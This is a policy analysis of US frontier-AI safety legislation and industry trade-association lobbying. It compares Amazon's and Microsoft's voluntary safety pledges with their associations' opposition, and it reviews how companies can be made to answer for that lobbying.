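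CCIA asked for a veto on 5 June, in *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026). It objected only to the audits. It did not object to published safety frameworks or incident reports, although it had asked Governor Hochul to veto the RAISE Act a year earlier and had opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. CCIA might still have disliked those duties, but three states had now adopted them, and it had apparently decided they were no longer worth opposing.

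CCIA's central passage is almost the same as one in NetChoice's testimony from ten days earlier. Both wrote that "no credible or standardized ecosystem" existed for such audits, then listed the same missing certification standards, licensing structures and oversight mechanisms. One probably copied the other, or a shared member or lobbyist supplied the text to both. Pritzker's office would have been wrong to treat the two as independent opinions.

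NetChoice ended its testimony on SB 315 with a note that its views "do not necessarily represent" those of its members, so the testimony doesn't show what any particular member thought of the bill.

John Curran, the state's Senate Republican leader, made the best case against the audits when he said that nothing in the original text would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. Legislators responded with amendments that specified who could do the audits and what they should cover, protected confidential information and delayed the start from 2027 to 2028. Schweikert reported that Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the emergency management agency and the nonprofit Secure AI had contributed to the amendments. Curran eventually co-sponsored the bill.

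After those changes, "impossible" was too strong. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights explained in *Show Your Work* (2026) that the audits check whether companies comply with their own standards. An auditor can find out whether a developer ran the tests it had promised without determining how dangerous the model is. The associations were right that no established profession did this work yet and that it would involve judgment, especially where a developer had written its framework vaguely. CCIA's alternative, to study first whether qualified auditors and standards existed, was reasonable, but Illinois had already left a year and a half for them to develop.

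OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Both had belonged to TechNet in 2025, so TechNet was probably again arguing against a bill that some of its own members wanted. OpenAI's position had changed the most, since it had opposed SB 1047 in 2024. According to Governing, it now praised "reverse federalism", in which states agree on similar laws that lead to a national framework. This is nearly the opposite of TechNet's request for a pause until the federal government acts, though both approaches would end in one national rule.

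Neither Amazon nor Microsoft seems to have taken a public position on SB 315. In an article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, NBC News reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill and that Google, xAI and Meta had not immediately replied to its questions.

Even so, Amazon was funding groups that opposed the bill. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* names it as a partner of Chamber of Progress, which had written against the bill. Amazon also belonged to TechNet and CCIA. At the same time, it was a large investor in OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that testified in favour. The membership evidence doesn't connect Microsoft to any of the bill's opponents.

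### Connecticut's broader law

CCIA also failed to stop SB 5 in Connecticut that spring. It opposed the bill at a committee hearing on 4 March and asked Governor Ned Lamont for a veto on 7 May, warning of "a fragmented regulatory environment", but Lamont signed it. SB 5 is a broad AI law, so it is weaker evidence of how the associations respond to frontier rules.

Four weeks after that request, CCIA recommended Connecticut's approach to Illinois Governor Pritzker. In its letter, CCIA praised Connecticut and Virginia for assessing whether a workable system of independent verification exists before requiring audits, and it linked to SB 5 in a footnote. CCIA could consistently have liked one section of the act and disliked the rest, but it did not mention in the letter that it had just tried to stop the act.

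### The FRONTIER Act and the federal floor

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It offered the associations a three-year pre-emption of new state rules, but in return large developers would have had to undergo outside safety audits twice a year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

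Jason Oxman, head of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), another technology trade association, praised the draft and looked forward to working with Congress on "preemptive federal AI legislation". Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that ITI's subsidiary, the ITI Institute, had flown a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. The aides returned four days before the draft's release. The drafters must have written most of such a long text before the trip, so the timing is better evidence of access than of influence over the text.

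ITI welcomed a bill with audits every six months at about the same time as CCIA told Illinois that credible auditors did not exist. They are different associations, and Oxman was praising the bill's pre-emption of state law, but the contrast suggests that at least part of the industry would accept audits if Congress also stopped states from adding their own requirements. The Washington Examiner, in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, found opposition to the draft from other industry groups, civil society and labour.

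Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in California and New York. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the main requirements increase with the size of the developer and include model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill, as introduced, would have stopped states from adding "new substantive obligations" on incident reports, outside audits or the disclosure of risks. Five days after the bill's introduction, Trahan's office published praise from nine organisations, which did not include CCIA.

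On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that changes this clause to floor pre-emption, under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Illinois could presumably keep its audits if they were stricter than the federal version, and New York could keep its 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Other states could go further. The full text was still unpublished at the end of the month, and details may change.

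A federal floor would do little for an association that wants one rule, because its members would have to follow both the new federal law and any stricter laws the states passed. It might help them indirectly, if a strong federal law left state legislators with less reason to act. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy advocacy group, made a similar argument on 1 December. He wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave the courts to resolve any direct conflicts.

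Schruers, who was on the same panel, said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He cared whether there was "a harmonized national approach or not". That leaves CCIA some room to accept a very strong floor, but he did not say that it would. CCIA again called for a "consistent national approach" in a statement the same day, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026). No association appears to have endorsed a floor since Trahan proposed it.

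Schruers sounded more flexible about audits than CCIA had in June, when it told Pritzker that the necessary standards did not exist. He said that legislators first had to define what an audit would measure, and suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization for standards.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Bills that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in January 2027 will have to start again in a House with a Democratic majority. *The New Congress Has a Unique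 Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the new members to want stricter rules but notes that Trump could veto them.

State legislators aren't waiting for the outcome. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, withdrew a bill in 2026 that would have required AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He plans to reintroduce it next session. He told the December panel that Congress should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but objected to stopping states from acting for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI".

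## Whether a firm's pledge and its association's opposition conflict

Amazon and Microsoft promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks and to hold back models they could not make safe. In 2024 and 2025, associations they paid opposed bills that would have required frontier developers to do similar things. Critics conclude that the companies wanted credit for the promises without being bound by them. That conclusion rests on four premises:

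1. The firm promised the conduct.
2. The bill required that conduct and little more.
3. The association spoke for the firm.
4. The firm could have dissented.

Doubts about whether tech companies act on their pledges predate the state bills. When seven companies made their White House commitments in July 2023, Fortune (2023) quoted James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit concerned with children and technology. He thought history showed that many tech companies "do not actually walk the walk" after pledging to act responsibly and support strong regulation.

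Even if all four premises are true, the firm hasn't contradicted itself. Someone can give a tenth of their income to charity and still oppose a law that makes everyone do so. A conflict arises when the reason for opposing the law is also a reason against keeping the promise, so an association's reasons matter as much as its registered position. If an association argues that publishing a safety framework is dangerous, its members shouldn't be publishing theirs, but they can consistently keep publishing if it argues that the fine for a late framework is too high.

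### What the two firms promised

The table compares the firms' frameworks with SB 53 as enacted. Its last column covers objections that associations linked to either firm raised to any version of the bill. Microsoft belonged to BSA. Amazon belonged to CCIA and TechNet and, according to Gizmodo, to the Consumer Technology Association (CTA).

| Duty | Pledged by Amazon | Pledged by Microsoft | Required by SB 53 | Objections from the firms' associations |
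|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, and comply with it | BSA warned of a "roadmap"; CCIA and TechNet wanted less detail |
| Set risk thresholds | Yes, for three risks | Yes, for three of the five risks it tracks | Describe how it sets them | BSA, CCIA and TechNet disputed the bill's definitions of danger |
| Withhold a model if risk stays too high | Yes, from release | Yes, and pause development | Only if its own framework promises this | None on SB 53; BSA and CCIA opposed the RAISE Act, which banned risky releases |
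| Outside testing | Yes, by specialist firms and academics | Yes, as suits the model's risk | Describe its use of outsiders (the July text also required audits) | BSA and CTA opposed the audits |
| Report incidents | No promise to tell the state | To regulators "as appropriate" | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | BSA, CCIA and TechNet wanted a more flexible deadline |
| Protect whistleblowers | Not in its framework | Yes, for concerns raised internally | Yes, for employees who manage these risks | CCIA and TechNet saw no need for a special law |
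| Face penalties | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation | CCIA and TechNet called the fine excessive |

The first premise holds for the top four rows, although some of the promises are weaker than they sound. In the Seoul text reproduced by AGORA, companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep its risks below their thresholds. Amazon's framework promises not to deploy such a model but doesn't promise to stop developing it, even though someone could steal it before its release. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment, but it has no thresholds yet for two of the risks it tracks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and says it is still studying how to evaluate them.

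Amazon's pledge also covers only models "developed by Amazon", so it doesn't apply to the Claude models that Amazon resells through Bedrock. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi et al., July 2025) assessed one of Amazon's own models under the framework. A year later, eWeek reported that the model was about to be retired (*Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life*). If Amazon trains fewer large models and sells more of other companies', its pledge will cover a shrinking share of its AI business. Microsoft's framework is slightly broader because it also covers other companies' models that Microsoft heavily fine-tunes.

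The promises in the bottom three rows are much weaker. Amazon's framework describes how staff respond to safety incidents but doesn't commit the company to reporting them to a government. When asked under the G7's voluntary reporting scheme whether it reports incidents publicly, Amazon didn't answer yes or no. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) instead describes a "structured approach" that balances transparency with security.

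Microsoft offers employees an anonymous internal channel and promises not to retaliate against those who raise concerns. SB 53 also protects employees who go to the attorney general, but Microsoft's framework doesn't mention them.

An association that objected to fines or to a special whistleblower law therefore didn't contradict anything Amazon had promised. The charge that the pledge and the opposition conflict has to rest mainly on the top four rows of the table.

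### Is a published framework a "roadmap"?

In its letter of 21 August 2025 opposing SB 53, the Business Software Alliance (BSA) warned that publishing safety protocols "risks creating a roadmap for bad actors to exploit". Its member Microsoft had published a framework six months earlier, and other members had also published frameworks. METR's December 2025 list of published policies includes three of the 40 members named in BSA's letter: Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI.

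A bad actor could learn little of use from these documents. In its current version, Microsoft rates a model's biological risk as critical if, for example, the model "significantly lowers the barriers" for a low-skilled person to make a known weapon. Readers learn what Microsoft is worried about, but not how to make a weapon. Microsoft also says that it encrypts the weights of high-risk models and restricts access to them, but a thief would already expect these precautions.

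Amazon discloses more. Its framework ends with a three-page security appendix covering background checks, hardware login tokens, a rule that two people must approve code changes, and the names of threat-detection systems. Amazon evidently thought this was safe to publish. Yet it belonged to both CCIA and TechNet, which were in the coalition that compared SB 53's publication requirement to making a bank reveal where its security cameras are.

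These examples don't refute BSA's narrower point about detail. The July text of SB 53 required "specific detail", and BSA was particularly concerned about detailed accounts of tests and safeguards. Microsoft's framework is general, and one could consistently think that a general account is safe but a detailed one isn't.

But the bill already let developers redact sensitive details, and BSA didn't mention this in its letter. In the Seoul commitments, according to the text in AGORA, companies similarly promised public transparency except where it would "increase risk" or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. Microsoft accepted that exception in 2024, and BSA never explained why a similar one in a statute would fail.

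This is the clearest conflict in the table. It became less important in September, when legislators removed the words "specific detail" and asked only for a description of the developer's approach.

### Outside tests and outside audits

BSA's objection to third-party audits looks like a similar conflict, because Microsoft promises outside assessment. On a closer reading, most of the conflict disappears.

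Microsoft says it will "engage qualified third parties to conduct evaluations" in ways that suit the model's risk. These outsiders sometimes test the model themselves through a programming interface and sometimes only review tests that Microsoft has run. Internal experts who are independent of the development team decide whether to bring outsiders in, and Microsoft discloses the outsiders' involvement "where applicable". Microsoft relies on its internal auditors and its board to check whether it follows the framework.

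The July text of SB 53 would have required an outside auditor to check each year, starting in 2030, whether a developer had complied with its own protocol. Microsoft has promised to let outsiders examine its models at its own discretion, but it has never promised to let them check its compliance. Instead of outside audits, BSA recommended internal assessments, which are close to what Microsoft's framework provides.

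Some of the Business Software Alliance's (BSA's) reasons fit Microsoft's practice badly, though. BSA argued that giving an auditor access to an AI system can create security concerns, but Microsoft already gives outsiders such access and requires them to meet its security standards. SecurityBrief Asia reported that Microsoft had worked on evaluations with government institutes in the US, the UK, Australia and Singapore, and had formed a testing alliance with 18 universities. Microsoft could probably manage an auditor's access as well.

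BSA's main reason was that no accepted standards existed for auditing AI or choosing an auditor. Nothing in Microsoft's framework contradicts that. The framework repeatedly describes risk assessment as a young field and calls for faster work on standards.

Amazon is in a similar position. It told the G7 scheme that Nemesys Insights had helped assess whether Nova Premier could assist with weapons of mass destruction, and that METR had helped assess whether it could automate AI research. CTA, which objected to the audits, could have pointed out that neither firm was checking Amazon's compliance with a law. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that the frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits". Amazon and Microsoft were not among the five, but the finding suggests that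 audits went beyond what the industry was already doing.

### Using the pledges as a reason to vote no

In August 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) used the voluntary White House commitments as part of its argument against SB 1047. In its floor alert, it told legislators that they should support a national approach to avoid fragmented rules, "which is why many of our members have signed on" to the commitments. It also argued that the federal government was acting, citing new draft guidance from the US AI Safety Institute.

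The alert's "many" is an overstatement. The commitments began with seven companies and CalChamber claimed about 13,000 members, so the passage must refer to a few very large firms. There is no firm evidence that Amazon or Microsoft belonged to CalChamber, but CCIA also published the alert, and Amazon was probably a CCIA member. A legislator could reasonably have taken the sentence to include Amazon.

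CalChamber cited the commitments as a reason to reject a law, but their text fits that argument awkwardly. The copy published by Digital Watch, a website on digital policy, describes them as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime". *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), by the law firm Jones Day, quotes the companies as intending them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The signatories had therefore accepted the pledges as a stopgap until there was a law.

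CalChamber had an answer to this, because the bipartisan legislation the White House had promised to pursue could only mean an act of Congress. On that reading, a company could sign the pledge in good faith and still oppose California's bill while it waited for Congress. But Congress had not passed a law to take SB 1047's place, and the national approach CalChamber was defending consisted of unenforceable promises and voluntary guidance.

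A year later, California's legislature drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. In the findings at the start of SB 53 (AGORA's copy), it acknowledged that the major developers had made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but said reporting had to be mandatory because not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

The legislature's inference is better when a bill copies the pledges, because such a bill costs companies little if they are keeping their promises, and the promises are no substitute for it if they aren't. Voluntary commitments are a good argument against a law only if the law would add large costs of its own, and then those costs are the real argument. SB 1047 would have added large costs, and most of CalChamber's flyer was about them.

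### How much the bills added

SB 1047 does not fit the second premise well. It would have imposed a legal duty of reasonable care, yearly outside audits and a shutdown capability, none of which the companies had promised in Seoul. The pledges also did not cover the bill's duties on operators of computing clusters, because Amazon and Microsoft had signed as developers of AI models and promised nothing about checking their cloud customers. Amazon could have kept every promise in its framework while opposing that part of the bill.

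SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk was its closest overlap with the Seoul commitments. But under the commitments, each company chooses its own risk threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it, whereas under the bill the attorney general could have asked a court to overrule the company's judgment. A firm might therefore sincerely fear the bill even though it had accepted the commitments.

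SB 53 fits much better, because the subjects it requires a framework to cover closely follow the Seoul text. Both include risk thresholds, safeguards linked to them, security for unreleased model weights and internal governance. Both are also lenient about outside involvement. Under the Seoul text, companies are to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that SB 53 set no particular standards and simply required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

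Neither firm's framework, however, provides what the law requires on the last of its ten subjects, the risk from a developer's internal use of its own models, including a model that gets around the controls on it. Microsoft's 2026 framework touches on the other nine subjects but barely addresses this one. Amazon's is also built around the decision to release a model. If SB 53 applied to the two firms, each would have to add a section on internal use.

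SB 53 also adds reports to the state, legal protection for some employees, and fines. Apart from the fines, these additions probably require "little more" of the firms than they had promised. Every law adds some means of enforcement, so if the fines were enough to defeat the second premise, no law could satisfy it.

The most important effect of SB 53 is to make a covered firm's own pledge enforceable. The law requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, although it doesn't require any company to withhold a dangerous model. If the framework promises to withhold such a model and the developer releases it anyway, the attorney general can seek a fine.

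It would also be unfair to treat BSA's August letter as opposition to the law that Newsom signed, because the letter was about the July text, which required audits and more detail than Microsoft had promised to publish. BSA was still listed as an opponent on 11 September, after both requirements had been dropped, but committee staff warned that some organisations might not have had time to update their positions.

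### Who spoke, and who kept quiet

The third premise, that the association spoke for the firm, is the weakest, because membership alone doesn't show that a firm approved a letter.

The pledges give a further reason to doubt that Microsoft drafted the "roadmap" passage. If it had, it would have been warning legislators about a kind of document that was on its own website. BSA's staff, or one of the many members that had no framework to publish, more likely wrote the passage. Microsoft may also have been worried only about the extra detail. The more sharply an association's argument conflicts with a member's practice, the less likely it is that the member supplied the argument, so the charge is hardest to prove where the contradiction is clearest.

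The fourth premise is easier to accept. Anthropic belonged to TechNet in June 2025 and supported SB 53 in its own name that September. Its letter took up about a page of the committee's analysis. Amazon and Microsoft had lobbyists in Sacramento and could have sent a letter just as easily, even if it endorsed only one duty, such as publishing a framework.

It would have been reasonable to expect a member to notice this bill, even though a company can't correct every letter from every association. Few state bills concern promises that a member has made in public to two governments.

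Silence still doesn't amount to opposition. The law probably didn't apply to either company when Newsom signed it, so they may not have cared enough to write. They may also have objected privately within their associations. The evidence supports a milder charge than hypocrisy. Both firms enjoyed the reputation that came with the pledges, helped fund groups that resisted making such pledges binding, and did not publicly distance themselves from those groups.

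### The case for one national rule

The most common defence is that the firms wanted a law, but from Congress. The pledges support this defence more than critics usually admit. The Seoul text repeatedly mentions companies' "home governments", which it defines as the governments of the countries where they are headquartered. Companies promised to share sensitive information with these governments where appropriate and to seek their views on thresholds. For Amazon and Microsoft, that means the US federal government, and neither company promised California anything.

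The argument for federal rules is also sensible. Companies sell the same model in every state, the worst risks cross state lines, and the federal government has the experts on weapons and national security. Even Anthropic, writing in support of SB 53, said that the subject was "ideally addressed at the federal level", but it thought AI would advance before Washington agreed on rules.

In his signing statement, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Governor Newsom defended California's role "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". SB 53 lets developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if the state accepts the federal rule as strict enough.

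The defence also doesn't explain what the associations wrote. BSA's introduction mentioned a single national law and acknowledged that states were again taking the lead, but its five numbered objections concern foundation models, prescriptive rules, definitions, audits and incident reports. BSA could have raised all five against an identical bill in Congress.

Complying with different jurisdictions' rules also seems easier in this field than in most. Microsoft now uses one framework for models covered by the EU's AI Act, California's law and New York's. Amazon answered many of the questions in its G7 report by referring readers to its own framework. If one document can serve several authorities, providing it to a second state is a modest burden. Different deadlines for reporting incidents are a greater burden, and conflicting audit rules could be a serious one.

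### Fines for paperwork errors

CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet complained in September 2025 that SB 53 could impose a $1 million fine for a "possible paperwork error". A firm can intend to publish a framework and still object to such a fine. Large companies miss deadlines, and a voluntary promise, unlike SB 53, gives them time to correct the mistake.

The fine is unlikely to have worried the largest members, and the law ties its size to the severity of the violation. A company might be more concerned about the publicity, or about customers using an official finding against it in their own lawsuits.

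A more serious problem with penalties is that fining companies for breaking promises they write themselves gives them a reason to promise less. A developer whose framework says it will "consider appropriate measures" can hardly violate it. The associations would have had a strong argument if they had made this their main point, because the law could have weakened the commitments its supporters wanted to preserve.

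The early evidence is mixed. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, the opposite of what this argument predicts. But it also thought the frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds or a clear statement of who decides. Microsoft's 2026 revision likewise added two risks after the laws were settled but set no thresholds for either.

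### Flexibility and the EU code

Methods for testing AI models change quickly and legislators are slow to amend statutes, so the companies reserved some freedom in Seoul. Under the Seoul text, their approaches "may evolve" if they explain the changes publicly. Microsoft expects to revise its framework "significantly over time", and Amazon calls its own "a living document".

This is a good argument against SB 1047, which would have written many safety practices into law, but a weak one against SB 53. Under SB 53, a developer may rewrite its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Microsoft promises to publish material revisions within the same period. SB 53 requires very nearly what the companies had already agreed to in Seoul.

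CalChamber's coalition nevertheless warned in July 2025 that publishing safeguards should not make developers "beholden" to them. It may have meant only that developers should be free to replace outdated safeguards with better ones. Read literally, though, the coalition was objecting to holding developers to their published commitments. That objection is much harder to reconcile with Amazon's pledge than anything the coalition wrote about fines.

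The companies' defenders can also point out that Amazon and Microsoft both signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies use it to show that they are complying with the binding AI Act. By signing, the two firms showed that they would accept legal duties on frontier safety, at least when one set of rules covered a very large market. It is therefore hard to argue that they made pledges only to avoid regulation.

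The same fact weakens some of the associations' arguments. If Microsoft could work with European rules on frontier models, the basic tasks of assessing severe risks and documenting the results must have been workable for it. The EU's rules were already law when the companies signed, so signing shows that they preferred the code to other ways of complying, not that they would have supported the law while legislators were writing it.

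### What competition does to a voluntary promise

Anthropic gave the best reply to the view that pledges are enough. In its letter supporting SB 53, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it warned that without the law, companies building ever more powerful systems might be increasingly tempted to cut their safety and disclosure work to keep up with rivals. Testing a model properly takes time and money, so a company that does less of it can release its model sooner. Each company may be willing to keep its promises if the others do, but none can be sure they will.

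If this is right, a company that intends to keep its pledge benefits from a law that binds its rivals. Opposing such a law makes sense only if the company thinks the law's extra costs outweigh that benefit or wants to remain free to do less than it pledged. The letters from BSA, CCIA and TechNet on SB 53 discuss the costs at length but don't address the problem of competition.

Assemblymember Bores believed that companies were already falling short of their promises. He told Andrews that after the companies made their commitments, "we saw behavior that didn't add up". He didn't name the companies, so the remark is not evidence against Amazon or Microsoft.

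Anthropic had its own interests in SB 53. It pointed out that the bill would formalise practices it already followed, so complying would be easier for it than for a rival with a weaker programme. It named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar approaches, and left out Amazon, its largest cloud supplier at the time. But Anthropic's self-interest doesn't make its argument wrong, and the argument applies to any company that takes its pledge seriously.

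SB 53 only partly solves the problem Anthropic described. It forbids large developers from saying one thing and doing another, and it makes changes to their frameworks public. But it sets no minimum standard for what developers must promise in their frameworks, so a developer can still weaken its own. In July 2026, after SB 53 had become law, the Future of Life Institute was urging Anthropic to reverse a change in version 3.0 of its safety policy.

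## Ways to make a firm answer for its association's lobbying

Companies rarely disagree publicly with a trade association they fund. The companies themselves, their shareholders and legislators can each act to change this. Investors and campaigners have already tried most of the options on climate policy, where many companies with emissions-cutting targets also fund associations that fight climate laws.

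### What a member can do by itself

The easiest step is for the firm to state its own position publicly, as Anthropic did in a letter supporting SB 53, which TechNet did not support. Legislators then know which members disagree with the association. The firm may lose some goodwill among other members, and the statement achieves little if nobody notices it. Hiar and Cama (2024), in *Climate strife divides US Chamber. Will departures follow?*, found that at least 37 companies had objected to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's climate policies while belonging to it, often in obscure reports that activist shareholders had requested. Ten of them had seats on its 84-member board. The Chamber still sued to block a federal climate disclosure rule that Microsoft and other members had welcomed.

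A firm can also object inside the association, which preserves its influence and may soften a letter before it goes out. Pfizer reported in 2023 that it had tried this with the Chamber's climate position and failed. Outsiders can't tell whether a firm objected privately or stayed silent unless someone records the objection. An association could name the dissenting members in its letters, instead of using a general disclaimer like NetChoice's in Illinois.

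A firm can also limit which of an association's programmes it funds. Walmart pays only for certain Chamber programmes, such as legal reform, that generally stay out of climate policy. Tracey Rembert of the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), an investor group, told Hiar and Cama that this is easier than leaving. But paying for one programme can free up the association's other money for lobbying the firm dislikes.

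A firm signals disagreement with its association most clearly by resigning. Apple and several utilities left the Chamber in 2009 over its opposition to a climate bill, and Exxon Mobil left an oil producers' association in 2022 after a review found the association "misaligned" with the company. Volvo left the European carmakers' association the same year because the group would not lobby for a faster phase-out of fossil fuel cars, according to Corporate Knights, a business magazine.

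A firm that resigns gives up its say in the association and the other benefits it was paying for. In Sustainable Views' *US companies remain with associations despite divergence on climate* (2024), sustainability executives said the conflict over climate could be "devastating", but that companies got too many other benefits from membership to take a real stand. A large association may also barely notice one member leaving. The US Chamber of Commerce claims about 300,000 dues-paying companies, and members were still complaining about its climate policies 15 years after Apple left.

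### How companies review their associations

In a review, a company compares its associations' lobbying with its own stated policy and publishes the differences. The main guide is the Global Standard on Responsible Climate Lobbying, which a group of investors launched in March 2022 after two years of consultation. Hodgson and Rembert (2022), in *Leading Lobbying Practices to Drive 1.5°C Policy Action*, summarise its 14 indicators. A company should:

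- commit publicly to lobbying, both directly and through associations, in line with the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C;
- make a board committee and a senior manager responsible for this;
- review all its associations every year and publish the results;
- disclose the fees it pays each association and any active role it has there;
- define what would make it escalate a disagreement or leave, and report what it did.

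Escalation can mean publicly challenging the association, withdrawing funding, or suspending or ending membership, according to a passage of the standard quoted by Trellis, a sustainable business publication.

The hardest part is deciding what counts as a conflict. Companies asked investors how to tell an association that rejects the climate goal from one that only opposes a particular bill. Hodgson and Rembert say a company should look at the association's record as well as its statements. The U.S. Chamber, for example, had spoken in favour of the Paris Agreement but had consistently opposed major climate policies for five years. They take this as evidence of a broad conflict rather than a series of tactical disagreements.

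Companies also have an interest in finding few conflicts. By late 2022, only about half a dozen of the more than 60 companies with climate lobbying reports had hired an outside auditor. The World Resources Institute's *6 Ways to Prevent Greenwashing and Risks from Trade Associations* reported notable errors in every internal audit that oil and gas companies had carried out over two years.

InfluenceMap, a London think tank, provides an outside check by scoring both companies and associations on their climate lobbying. Its analysts use seven kinds of source, such as consultation responses and media reports, to answer 13 questions about each organisation. They score each answer from −2 to 2 where there is enough evidence. The overall score runs from 0%, fully opposed to climate policy, to 100%, fully supportive. InfluenceMap separately rates how accurately companies disclose their lobbying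 and how well they review their associations (InfluenceMap, 2024).

InfluenceMap's *Microsoft* profile scores the company 79% for its own lobbying and 64% for its trade associations' lobbying. A good review should explain the difference.

Microsoft's *Sustainability Policy Alignment* (2024) compares the company's positions on eleven climate policies with those of eight US organisations, marking each organisation as supportive, opposed, mixed or without a position on each policy. It found that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed two disclosure rules Microsoft supported. Microsoft promised to "redouble efforts to engage" with associations where it found a conflict, but did not set a deadline or say what would make it leave. InfluenceMap criticised the company for leaving out foreign associations such as BusinessEurope and for not mentioning that a Microsoft executive sat on the Chamber's board.

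### Whether the reviews changed the associations

InfluenceMap (2021) examined the 24 reviews published by companies in a group of large emitters and found that none fully met investors' expectations. The mining companies BHP and Rio Tinto had published the first reviews, in 2017 and 2018, but InfluenceMap thought weaknesses in them had hidden how little the associations' lobbying had improved. Rio Tinto has made little progress since. InfluenceMap's *Rio Tinto Group Disclosure Scorecard* gave its review process 6 points out of 14 in February 2023, and the same score in 2024 and 2025.

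Later evidence was more encouraging. InfluenceMap's *Climate Action 100+ Target Companies and Climate Policy Engagement* (2025) found that a record 69 of 165 large emitters were taking and reporting steps to find and address conflicts with their associations. The share of companies whose lobbying conflicted with climate goals fell by 5% in 2024, to 23%. InfluenceMap attributed this mainly to improvements in lobbying through associations, and credited investor pressure.

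That is the best available evidence that the reviews do some good, but it doesn't show that they caused the change. A company's score could improve because an association changed its position, the company left the association, or climate politics shifted for everyone. Only two of the 165 companies broadly met InfluenceMap's standard for a good review, and 1% reported their lobbying in accurate detail. In a wider group of the world's largest companies, nearly 90% disclosed little or nothing meaningful about lobbying through associations (*InfluenceMap's Disclosure on Corporate Climate Policy Engagement (2025)*).

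### What Amazon and Microsoft disclose

Amazon and Microsoft both publish lists of the associations they pay, but each list omits information that the other includes. The table draws on Amazon's *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* (2025) and Microsoft's *Trade Association (501c6) Memberships FY24*, which covers the year to June 2024.

| | Amazon, 2025 | Microsoft, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
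| Smallest payment listed | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| Amount paid to each group | Not given | Given as a range |
| Part of the payment used for lobbying or politics | Not given | Given in dollars |
| Payments covered | Those made through its Public Policy Office | Those of its US Government Affairs department |
| Types of group | Associations, coalitions, charities and others | Trade associations only |

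Amazon's list, the more revealing one for SB 53, shows that it paid seven of the nine organisations that registered opposition to the bill, including CalChamber but not BSA or the Insights Association. Amazon also paid seven of the eight organisations that signed the May 2025 letter against New York's RAISE Act, all but BSA. It made these payments in the year legislators passed the two bills, but the payments could have come before or after the opposition letters, and some may have been for events or research instead of dues.

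The list doesn't show how much of that opposition Amazon paid for. In the same document, Amazon discloses a $250 donation to Assemblymember Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, and $50,000 to TechNet's political committee in California, but not what it paid TechNet itself. Amazon also says it "may not agree with all the positions of each organization". Hodgson and Rembert list this kind of boilerplate among the practices that frustrate investors most, because it doesn't identify any disagreements.

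Microsoft gives more financial detail. It paid the U.S. Chamber between $500,000 and $999,999 in one fiscal year, including $283,500 for lobbying or political work. Two months after that year ended, the Chamber asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047. Microsoft also paid Tech:NYC between $25,000 and $99,999, including $3,600 for lobbying or political work.

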